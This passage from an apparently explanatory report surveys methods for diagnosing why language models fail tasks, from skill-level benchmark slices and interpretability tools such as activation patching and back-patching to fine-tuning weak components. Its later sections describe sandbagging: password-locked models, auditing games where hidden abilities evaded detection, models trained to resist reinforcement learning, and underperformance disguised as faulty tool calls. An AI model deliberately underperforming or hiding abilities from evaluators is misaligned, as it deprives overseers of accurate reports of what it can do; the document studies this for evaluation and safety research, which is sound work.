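A coarser method lists the skills each question requires without rating how much of each it demands. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-offs of Foundation Models*, had GPT-4o write a solution to each of 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks and name the skill used in each step. They then scored each model on every *skill slice*, which is all the questions that use a given skill. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall scores within 0.4 points of one another, but Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

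A low score on a slice may come from another skill that the same questions require. If most questions about molar mass include a diagram, a model with poor vision will score low on them even if its chemistry is good. Moayeri and colleagues therefore tested each skill separately with short questions, asking each question five times. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills with lower slice scores (correlation of −0.675). Contradictions are good evidence of weakness, since at least one of the answers must be wrong, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

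### When demands rise together

All these methods need tasks whose demands vary separately. Suppose each task has the same rating for reasoning and for length, and the log odds of success are 4 minus that rating. Poor reasoning, an inability to sustain long tasks, or an equal mixture of the two could explain this pattern. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Both demands at 3 | Both demands at 5 | Reasoning 5, length 1 | Reasoning 1, length 5 |
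|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reasoning matters | 73% | 27% | 27% | 95% |
| Only length matters | 73% | 27% | 95% | 27% |
| Both matter equally | 73% | 27% | 73% | 73% |

The three explanations predict the same results on every existing task, so analyzing those tasks can't show which is correct. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*. Running the model more times on the same tasks wouldn't help, but adding a few short, hard tasks or long, easy ones would.

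*The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (Gu and Xu, 2017) gives the exact conditions for avoiding this problem in DINA when the slip and guess probabilities must also be estimated from the test results. Each skill needs at least one task that requires only that skill, and at least three tasks in total that require it. If one single-skill task is set aside for each skill, no two skills may be required by exactly the same remaining tasks. The four-task example breaks this last rule because both remaining tasks require both skills. Adding another task that requires only reading pictures would fix it.

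Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 test-takers on a longer test with the same flaw. In one set of estimates, the guess probabilities for the two single-skill tasks were about 20% each, which was correct. In another, they were 32% and 5%, and these estimates fitted the data exactly as well. This matters for diagnosis because passing a task is much stronger evidence of a skill if 5% of test-takers without it would pass than if 20% would.

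Demands are usually correlated but not identical, so the evaluator can separate them with enough tasks. In a linear model with two demands that correlate at 0.8, estimating each one's effect takes about 2.8 times as many tasks as it would if they were uncorrelated, for the same precision. At 0.95, it takes about ten times as many. Two pairs of ADeLe's demands correlate above 0.8, and volume correlates strongly with many of the others. The rule for choosing questions reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it. A question at level 4 for logical reasoning can also be at level 4 for volume, so a model that fails on long tasks may appear to reason badly.

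When two demands rise together across tasks, either one will predict failure, so accurate predictions don't show which one caused it. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their ratings predicted success about as well as all 19, so the other ratings could be wrong or irrelevant with little effect on the predictions. They call their explanations causal, but the profiles are better treated as hypotheses about which ability limits the model. An evaluator can test such a hypothesis by changing one demand and running the model again.

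### Unexplained results on METR's tasks

In 2026, a researcher tried to find out why AI agents do better on some of METR's software tasks than on others that take people equally long. For each task, the researcher measured the gap between the success rate that a model's time-horizon curve predicts and the actual rate, averaged over four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4 then explored each task and rated it on about 25 factors, mostly yes-or-no, such as whether the task resembles common training material, whether the agent can check its own score with little effort, and whether success requires new ideas.

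The researcher found almost no signal and judged the approach unpromising. The three factors chosen in advance as the most likely explanations had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the wrong direction. Of the remaining factors, only one, whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

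This is weak evidence that the factors don't matter. All the tasks were software tasks that a program can grade, so they may have differed too little to show an effect. The yes-or-no ratings were crude, and the researcher had checked only some of them. The method also attributes to length any effect that length shares with another factor. If tasks that need new ideas are also long, the time-horizon curve already accounts for much of their difficulty. In a linear model, a factor that correlates with length at 0.8 would show only 36% of its true effect in the variation that length doesn't explain.

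The researcher still thinks agents' abilities are very uneven, and suspects the causes are how closely a task resembles the training data and whether the agent can reach a solution through small, measurable improvements.

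## Locating the failure inside the model

Transcripts, component tests and demand ratings all rely on a model's inputs and outputs. When a model can recall two facts separately but fails to combine them, its wrong answer doesn't show where the process failed. An evaluator who has the model's weights can look for the failure in its internal computations.

### Layers and internal states

A language model splits its text into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of *layers* (Llama 3 8B has 32). In each layer, *attention* copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. The MLPs seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. A token's list of numbers after a given layer is called an *internal state*. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's internal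 state to choose the next token.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete it in two steps, the model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, the intermediate answer, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Information normally moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and each layer has its own weights. If the model works out "John Lennon" at layer 15 but only layers 5 to 10 can recall Lennon's wife, it can't complete the second step. Written reasoning avoids this problem because a name the model has written down passes through all the layers again.

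### Decoding a state

*Decoding*, the weakest of the three main tools, reads out what a state contains. An evaluator can train a simple classifier on many states or use Patchscopes, which has the model describe its own state. With Patchscopes, the evaluator copies the state into the placeholder at the end of a different prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions. If the model continues by describing John Lennon, the copied state contained information about him.

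Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed questions that a model could answer without being told the song, or without being told that the question was about its performer. They compared questions a model answered correctly with questions it failed despite knowing both facts. At the end of the word "Imagine" or its equivalent, they could decode the intermediate answer in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers. For Llama 3 8B, the share was 46% for both successes and failures, but the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average in successes and at layer 11.9 in failures. The intermediate answer appeared later in failures in four of the six models and slightly earlier in the other two.

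Decoding can miss information that is present in a model. On questions the models answered correctly, Biran and colleagues could decode the final answer at the last token only 71% to 86% of the time, even though the models were about to give it. Decoding can also find information that the model doesn't use.

### Activation patching

An evaluator can test whether a model uses an internal state by changing the state and checking whether the answer changes. *Activation patching* does this by replacing the state with one from another run or layer. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking a model for the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. They replaced the representation of France at the last token with that of China and checked whether the answer changed to "renminbi". Such swaps had the predicted effect 85% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 97%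 of the time in Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing "official currency" with "capital", which should change the answer to "Paris", worked only about 56% of the time in Llama and 55% in Qwen.

A successful swap shows that the state at that place influences the answer, and that the influence depends on which country the state represents. This is much better evidence of a two-step process than finding "France" by decoding. It doesn't show that the model always answers this way, since it may have other ways of reaching the same answer.

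Patching needs controls because almost any large change to a state can alter the output. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) compares meaningful patches with random ones of the same size. In one condition the random patches alone scored about 51%, so the study left that condition out of the comparison.

### Suppressing or amplifying a part

The third tool weakens or strengthens part of the model. If suppressing a part lowers the score, the model was relying on it. Biran and colleagues blocked the last token from receiving information from the token where the first step ends, seven layers at a time. Combining this test with decoding, they found signs that relevant information had passed between the two tokens in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

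Interventions can also distinguish the parts of a model that serve each step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, intervened on individual attention heads, the units that make up attention in each layer, in GPT-2 Large. Some heads mainly affected the intermediate answer, others mainly affected the final one, and many affected both. Those that mainly affected the intermediate answer tended to be in earlier layers.

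The effect of suppressing part of a model can depend on the task. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) suppressed the 20 heads that attended most to images in PaliGemma 3B, a small model that processes pictures and text. The share of captions that a judge model rated accurate fell from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions about the images stayed at 68%. Someone who had tested the model only on the questions might have concluded that the heads did nothing useful.

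The most informative result for telling a missing capability from an incidental cause is a score that rises when the evaluator suppresses something inside the model. Suppression adds no facts or computation, so the rest of the model must already have been able to produce the right answer.

#### Comparing 9.8 with 9.11

Transluce, an AI research laboratory, reported a case like this in October 2024. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.8. Many of the neurons (single units within the MLPs) active on the question were associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. When Transluce suppressed neurons of this kind, the model answered correctly. The associations plausibly explain the mistake, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September. If so, the model could compare decimals, but an irrelevant ordering interfered.

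The explanation depends on knowing what each neuron responds to. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used another model to describe every neuron in this one. By automated measures, the descriptions are about as good as a human expert's, but individual ones can still be wrong. Researchers could also choose neurons to fit the result they want, because a wrong answer to a question with two options is easy to flip and a model has many neurons to choose from. A demanding test would choose the neurons using some pairs of numbers and then measure accuracy on others. Suppressing those neurons should improve accuracy on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 without reducing it on pairs like 9.12 and 9.11, where the order of the verses gives the right answer.

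### When the first step finishes too late

Biran and colleagues suspected that many two-step failures occur because the model finds the intermediate answer after the layers that could have used it. To test this, they invented *back-patching*. They ran the model on the question and recorded a state from a higher layer, then ran it again and copied that state into a lower layer at the same token. The lower layers could then use what the model had already computed.

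Back-patching repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and on which token they patched.

| Model | Failures repaired by patching the end of the first step | Failures repaired by patching the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

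These figures count a failure as repaired if *any* combination of source and target layer produced the right answer. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is impractical as a way to run a model because only some of the copies work. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible combinations. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed for 39% of the questions, the same share as in the first column for Llama 3 8B.

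Luck probably doesn't explain all the successful copies, because they were not spread evenly over the layers. For the last token in Llama 2 13B, for instance, they mostly went from high layers to low ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But without a control that copied irrelevant states between the same layers, the repair rates are only an upper limit on how many failures came from bad timing. Choosing the right copy out of 496 also requires knowing the correct answer, and that choice can supply up to 9 bits of information.

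*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) cites earlier work on a similar repair, in which letting lower layers attend to higher ones improved answers to multi-step questions.

An experiment on a much smaller model suggests why the higher layers cannot do the second step. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts, so the researchers knew exactly what it had seen. The model failed whenever it had seen the second fact only by itself in training, never as the second step of a longer question. Its lower layers had formed the intermediate answer correctly, but its upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output, not to look up a new fact. A version that passed its states through the same layers twice succeeded on every type of question. The researchers trained that version separately, so its success does not show that the original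 model had a hidden ability to combine the facts.

### Whether the intermediate answer reached the right place

An intermediate answer can also fail to reach the token where the model needs it. Yao and colleagues divided two-step questions into three groups. In the "correct" group, the model got both single facts and the full question right. In the "inconsistent" and "incorrect" groups, it knew both facts but got the full question wrong. A failure was "inconsistent" if the model could use the same second fact in a different two-step question, and "incorrect" if it never could. The table shows how often Yao and colleagues could decode each piece of information in Llama 3 8B.

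| Information and where they looked for it | Correct (1,005 questions) | Inconsistent (1,032) | Incorrect (1,240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate answer, end of the first step | 63% | 75% | 49% |
| Intermediate answer, last token | 68% | 60% | 18% |
| What the second step asks for, last token | 67% | 49% | 28% |
| Final answer, last token | 57% | 23% | 18% |

In the "incorrect" group, the intermediate answer rarely reached the last token, and when it did, it first appeared around layer 21, compared with layer 13 for correct answers. In the "inconsistent" group, it usually reached the last token but didn't lead to the final answer. Yao and colleagues suggest the signal was too weak. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern.

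They then tried a different repair for each problem. Copying the state from the end of the first step directly to the last token should help if the intermediate answer never reached that token. This usually worked better for the "incorrect" group, while back-patching worked better for the "inconsistent" group. The difference between the groups is better evidence than either success alone, because a general benefit from patching would not produce it.

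The labels are tentative. In the "incorrect" group, the last token was also less likely to contain what was requested in the second step, so the problem may not be confined to the intermediate answer. The evidence for a weak signal is indirect, because back-patching both strengthens what the model has found and gives it more layers to work with. In the "inconsistent" failures in Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer reached the last token at around layer 10, earlier than in the successes, so lateness does not explain those failures well.

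### Layer-order inversion

In all these accounts, the model finds the intermediate answer first and uses it to find the final one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenged this in *Layer-Order Inversion* by studying questions with up to four steps. They sorted the questions by whether Llama 3 8B answered them correctly and whether it could recall each fact separately.

| Result | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps | Total |
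|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every fact known | 609 | 330 | 275 | 1,214 |
| Wrong answer, every fact known | 420 | 477 | 397 | 1,294 |
| Wrong answer, at least one fact missing | 301 | 451 | 168 | 920 |

On 1,294 of the 3,428 questions (38%), the model knew every fact it needed but still failed. Missing knowledge therefore accounts for fewer than half of its failures. The table leaves out questions that the model answered correctly without knowing all the facts.

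When the model knew every fact, it answered 59% of the two-step questions correctly and 41% of both the three-step and the four-step ones. If it had to make each connection between steps separately, with the same chance of success each time, its scores would have been about 59%, 35% and 21%. The questions may differ in other ways, but the scores suggest that the model sometimes answers longer questions correctly without working through every step.

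Liu and colleagues found more direct signs of this with Patchscopes. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they could decode the final answer at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but could decode the first intermediate answer, at the end of the question's subject, only from layer 5.6. They call this *layer-order inversion*. Among questions where they could decode both answers, the final answer appeared at an earlier layer in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions (95% confidence interval 61% to 77%).

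One explanation is that early layers retrieve many possible answers at once, prompted by the wording of the whole question, and later layers select one. A question that ends by asking for a capital city could lead the early layers to retrieve several capitals before the model has identified the country. On this view, a model that has stored every fact it needs can still fail because its early layers retrieve the right answer too weakly or its later layers don't select it.

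#### What this does to the "too late" diagnosis

If a model can find the final answer without first finding the intermediate one, a late intermediate answer doesn't necessarily explain a failure. Back-patching, which copies a later state into an earlier layer, can't show whether the lateness caused the failure, because two competing accounts both predict that it will help. Biran and colleagues take a successful back-patch as evidence that the first step had finished too late. Liu and colleagues argue that the copied state instead strengthens the early recall of possible final answers.

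The evidence for inversion comes mostly from decoding, and an answer that can be decoded at layer 4 may not affect the model's output. Patchscopes is also unreliable in early layers, where it often produces common names, such as those of countries, that may match the answer by chance. Liu and colleagues still found the inversion in Llama 3 8B after discarding the 90% of outputs least relevant to the question. But in GPT-J, the other model they tested, the first intermediate answer came first on average, even on four-step questions.

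Liu and colleagues also tested whether the early information matters by corrupting states and measuring how much less likely the correct answer became. In GPT-J, corrupting early states at the last tokens reduced that likelihood more than corrupting them at the subject, but in Llama 3 8B it reduced it much less. Llama 3 8B, the model with the clearest inversion, therefore seems to rely little on the early answer.

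The "too late" diagnosis remains plausible for many two-step failures, especially since Yao and colleagues could change the final answer by swapping the intermediate one. For longer chains, the order in which answers become decodable is not enough to support it. Repeating the swap on four-step questions would be a better test. If replacing the first intermediate answer changes the final one to match, the model is using the chain.

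### Images that reach the text circuits late

Timing may also explain why some models answer questions about pictures less well than questions about text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same five tasks in both forms, such as counting objects in a picture or in a list. They identified the parts of each model that mattered for each version, then swapped them between versions. The parts that processed the question and produced the answer were interchangeable, but the parts that processed the picture or list were not. The states at the image tokens resembled those for the equivalent text only in later layers, after much of the information had moved to later tokens.

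Nikankin and colleagues therefore copied later image states into earlier layers, a method called back-patching. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. Pixtral 12B gained 17.8 points at judging the mood of a scene, but no model gained more than 2.4 points at recalling facts about a pictured person or landmark. As a control, they also back-patched the text versions, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases, so the benefit was not just from extra computation.

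In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested models on factual questions about pictures. They asked each model to name what was in the picture and dropped the question if the model was wrong. Even so, 11 of 14 models recalled fewer facts from pictures than from text. LLaVA-MORE 8B, for example, answered 23% of the questions correctly from pictures, while the text model it was built on answered 41% correctly. In three LLaVA models that did much worse with pictures, a classifier could reliably identify the pictured object only from the middle or later layers, but in two models that lost little or no accuracy, it could do so from early layers.

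They tried three repairs on questions that these LLaVA models got wrong and their text versions got right.

| Repair | Failures repaired, on average |
|---|---|
| Back-patching the image states | 13% |
| Copying early MLP outputs from the text model to random positions | 16% |
| Copying the same outputs to the most promising position | 35% |

Back-patching did no better than patching at random positions. Venhoff and colleagues used one fixed range of layers for each model instead of searching for the best combination, which may explain why their repair rate was so much lower than the rates Biran and colleagues found. The 35% is also hard to interpret because the copied outputs came from a model that had received the object's name, so they may have contained the recalled fact itself. The researchers also chose the position by how much it favoured the text model's answer. The result supports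 their view that the missing part is early recall, but it doesn't show that the LLaVA models could have recalled the facts on their own with better timing.

A study of PaliGemma 3B by Shanbhag and colleagues further complicates the account. They found that the model's image states already grouped similar parts of a picture together before the first layer and changed little in the layers above. If so, copying later image states into earlier layers should make little difference in this model, and any delay would be in when the text tokens take in information from the image. The researchers also copied early states into late layers, which barely changed the output for image tokens but changed it enormously for text tokens. The text tokens included the one from which the model produces its answer, which weakens this comparison as evidence.

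### Access, scale and added ability

These methods require the model's weights or special access from its developer, so outside researchers can use them on open models such as Llama, but usually not on the leading commercial ones. Developers can study their own models. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how Anthropic traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic had full access, but it warns on its Transformer Circuits Thread that its examples are success cases and capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

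Most of the evidence comes from models that are small or old by late-2026 standards. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters, and the largest model that Biran and colleagues tested was Llama 3 70B. Having too few layers at the right point may matter less in larger models, or in models that pass information through the same layers more than once.

An intervention can also add an ability instead of revealing one. Back-patching lets a state pass through some layers twice, so the model does more computation than it normally could before answering. If this corrects the answer, it is evidence that the weights contain what is needed to combine the facts, but not that the model can combine them when it runs normally. This objection applies less to suppressing a part of the model, since that adds no computation.

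An evaluator without access to the weights can still test the timing explanation by letting the model write out its reasoning, so that it names the pictured object in text before recalling facts about it. If late recognition was the problem, this should help more with pictures than with text. With written reasoning, Pixtral Large's accuracy on the questions Venhoff and colleagues used rose from 56% to 71% with pictures, but only from 68% to 72% with text. LLaVA-1.5 7B, one of the models with late recognition, scored 19% with pictures without written reasoning and 18% with it.

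## Training the weak component

An evaluator who can change a model's weights can also train it on the component that seems weak, then rerun the composite test. The training data should contain no examples of the target capability. For example, to find out whether misread pictures explain low scores on puzzles, the evaluator would train the model to describe pictures without showing it any puzzles.

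If a little training on the weak component raises the composite score a lot, that component was probably limiting the score. A small gain is harder to interpret because the task may have a second bottleneck, the training may not have worked, or the model may lack the target capability. Retesting each component after the training helps distinguish these explanations.

### Training on the parts of a chart question

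In *ChartProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) divided the skills needed to answer questions about charts into perception (such as counting bars), grounding (matching a label to its bar) and simple reasoning (a single operation, such as a sum). A program used the code that drew 1,000 bar charts to write questions about them, so the correct answers were exact. The researchers then trained three open models on one or more of these skills, but never on complex questions, and tested them on 500 complex questions about other charts.

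The table gives some of the results for bar charts. The first three scores are percentages of correct answers. The last measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the text of the model's answers matches the reference answers.

| Model | Trained on | Perception | Grounding | Simple reasoning | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Nothing | 36.8 | 52.1 | 53.5 | 24.0 |
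| InternVL-3.5-8B | Perception | 85.9 | 55.6 | 49.0 | 36.7 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Grounding | 42.3 | 71.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Simple reasoning | 46.2 | 53.8 | 68.4 | 36.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | Nothing | 0.3 | 26.6 | 6.5 | 17.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | Perception and grounding | 72.3 | 64.2 | 7.7 | 18.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | All three | 73.6 | 65.5 | 45.3 | 26.2 |

Khoshnoodi and Bargal conclude that weak simple skills cause much of the failure on complex questions. InternVL's results are poor evidence for this, because its complex score rose by almost the same amount whichever skill it was trained on, though the effects on its component scores differed widely. Training on grounding, for example, lowered its simple reasoning score by 18 points.

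A gain that doesn't depend on which skill improved probably has another cause, and answer format is a likely one. The researchers note that many near misses were correct answers surrounded by extra words. If the reference answer is "42", the reply "The answer is 42" would get only about 22 points. Many of the training questions call for a number or a label, so training on any of the skills could have taught the model to answer briefly. Training another copy of the model on short answers to questions unrelated to charts would have measured this effect.

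Comparing one kind of training with another largely avoids the problem. Qwen3.5-9B, the third model, scored 13.3 on complex bar-chart questions after training on grounding alone and 28.1 after training on grounding and perception. The trends were similar when the number of training examples was kept equal. The extra perception training also raised the score on pictures without charts, from 32.3 to 57.2, so perception does look like a real barrier for Qwen.

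LLaVA's results suggest a second bottleneck. Khoshnoodi and Bargal attribute its small gains to an inability to read charts, but when training raised its perception score from 0.3% to 72.3%, its complex score hardly changed. Its simple reasoning was still very poor. Training on all three skills improved simple reasoning too, but the complex score rose only to 26.2. The remaining problem could be weak multi-step reasoning, or the model may have learned the simple skills only for questions worded like those in training.

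#### Misleading results from training

Training can fail to help because it changes the wrong part of the model. *Position* (2025) reports that on one set of visual tasks, models soon stopped improving unless training also changed the part that processes images. Khoshnoodi and Bargal kept that part fixed.

Training can also damage another skill that the test requires. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 73% on an instruction-following test after two passes through one set of training data, but only 34% after eight. If a composite test shows no gain, an evaluator might not realise that one component improved while another got worse.

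The training data also do not always show which component improved. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that training on text alone improved models' perception of diagrams, partly because the models checked their own reasoning more. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that scores on visual reasoning benchmarks rose at each stage of training, but separate measures of vision and reasoning did not consistently improve.

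### Revealing an ability or teaching one

When training helps, it may have taught the model a new skill or revealed one it already had. In the second case, the model failed for some other reason, such as not realising what the task required. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" The model could reasonably answer "4" or "a simple addition problem". One worked example may be enough to show which kind of answer the user wants, but it can't teach arithmetic to a model that doesn't know any.

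They propose measuring how much a model learns in bits. Just before the model trains on each example, the evaluator records its loss, −log₂(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The *excess description length* (EDL) after n examples is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and L is the trained model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 3 bits per example and end at 1 bit after 100 examples. The first drops to 1 bit after one example, so its EDL is 102 − 100, or 2 bits. The second stays at 3 bits for 50 examples and then drops to 1 bit, so its EDL is 200 − 100, or 100 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the second model had to learn much more.

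EDL per example falls steadily as the training set grows if training reveals an ability the model already has, but it may rise at first if training teaches a new one. Answer formats complicate this pattern because a model usually learns the format quickly and the ability slowly. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that changing 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. So few parameters can't store much new knowledge, which suggests that most of what the task required was already in the model.

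How much information a model needs to learn a task depends on what it has already learned. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication can reduce the information it needs for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100. This suggests a test for a bottleneck. If training on a component makes the composite task much quicker to learn, the model probably lacked that component.

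### Password-locked models

To check whether fine-tuning reliably reveals abilities, researchers need models known to have an ability they don't show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the good performance without the password.

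Training on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred correct demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Demonstrations from a weaker model didn't fully restore performance, however many the researchers used.

Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell good answers from bad ones, recovered most of the hidden performance at writing and criticising code. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model that was very bad at it, and so produced too few correct solutions for the training to reward.

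These locks were probably easier to remove than some others. In a toy task, unlocking models that had learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned it afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they had specially trained the hidden abilities, which may have made those abilities easier to recover.

#### Hiding locked models among ordinary ones

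*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem, in which one team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities on some evaluations, and a second team had to identify those two. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored the hidden performance in both, but the second team ran out of time to try this on the evaluation where one of them, Oak, was underperforming. The second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

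The main difficulty was that ordinary models improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on hard science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. The gains were probably also inflated, because the team kept the training checkpoint of each model that scored best on the evaluation. In a later analysis, one demonstration raised Oak's score on computer-security challenges by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Much of the gain from the demonstration must therefore have come from something other than removing the lock.

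Gains from training are easier to interpret when a reference model with no hidden ability gets the same training. Taylor and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems, so a gain of that size in another model is weak evidence of a hidden ability. On tic-tac-toe, most models scored nearly 100% after training on one demonstration. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the moves they had just learned. If a reference model that can't play the game improved just as much, that would reveal this leakage through training.

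Improvement on untrained tasks is not a reliable sign of a hidden ability either. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations in one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. But Llama 3.1 8B, which had no hidden ability, gained 10 points on the reasoning problems after training on a programming task. Oak had a hidden ability, but training on other tasks did not restore it.

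#### Harder tests

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a method's success on a model that is easy to unlock is little evidence of how well it would work on a harder one. They trained models to find flaws in computer code but withhold those that a weaker reviewer would probably miss. Their strongest model resisted both prompting and training on unrelated conversations. They rate its resistance to training in general as partial, and they tested training on the task itself for only two steps.

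Fine-tuning results also vary from one attempt to the next. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared full fine-tuning on 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations and found that results varied less with more demonstrations. An evaluator who tries fine-tuning once, with only a few demonstrations, may therefore miss an ability that a second attempt would reveal.

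### Fine-tuning in tests of dangerous capabilities

Tests that vary only the prompt can show the worst behaviour an evaluator has found, but the model may be capable of worse. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) therefore recommends also changing the model itself. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, developers commonly elicit capabilities by prompting a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, or by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task.

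SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes biology tests on the planned release version of an OpenAI model and a helpful-only version. Comparing the two can show whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it, but not which other component is weak.

OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone train the model to be more dangerous. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first trained a version that almost never refused requests. They then used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

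Biology scores rose substantially. On one test, the original model had scored zero because it refused to answer, and the trained model did better than the human experts. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding web browsing, so the original low scores were largely not due to weak biological skill. They also created training data for finding errors in laboratory protocols, the skill furthest below expert level in early tests, but the trained model still fell short of the experts at it.

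Cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints, so the test could have been too hard to show some improvement. The original model had never refused these tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches.

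The result is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked cybersecurity skills, since the training may have targeted a component that wasn't limiting the score. A scaffold that managed time and tools better might have raised the score more. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that their training data covered only some of the relevant skills.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the trained versions did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either field. Newer models have far exceeded that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the more serious "Critical" level in September 2026.

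Outsiders can't attribute a gain to one component unless they know how the developer elicited the model's performance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests and found that all of them were weak at listing elicitation conditions in detail.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*. If it deliberately gets one component wrong, the failure looks like an ordinary weakness in that component. Oak often failed the security challenges by making faulty tool calls, which an evaluator might reasonably attribute to a weak incidental subskill. The second team noticed these errors but could not rule out that they were unintentional, because Llama 3.1 8B made similar ones.

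Testing each component separately doesn't settle why a model failed. The model could underperform on the same component in its separate test, which would seem to confirm the weakness. It could also pass every separate test and fail only the composite task, which would look like trouble combining the parts.

Fine-tuning can provide good evidence that a model already had the ability. The evidence is strongest when a few demonstrations restore high performance on new problems but don't help a model that lacks the ability. Such evidence doesn't show that the model was holding back deliberately, because it may have misunderstood the task or never received a suitable prompt. Taylor and colleagues suggest that evaluators prioritize restoring performance over identifying the cause, since good training can remove underperformance whether or not it was deliberate.

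A model may still be sandbagging even if training doesn't improve its score. If a task is too hard for human experts, there may be nobody who can write correct demonstrations. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it can reward good attempts only if the model makes them. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models trained to resist reinforcement learning kept their scores low on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing well on unrelated ones. A model might also perform well only when it recognises that it is in training. Taylor and colleagues caution that models which reason about when to underperform may be harder to unlock than password-locked ones.

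An evaluator can learn more from a failed training attempt by first testing the training method on a similar model that has the ability but has been trained not to show it. If the method restores the ability in that model but doesn't improve the model under test, it becomes more plausible that the model under test lacks the ability.

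## When a missing capability is the safety argument

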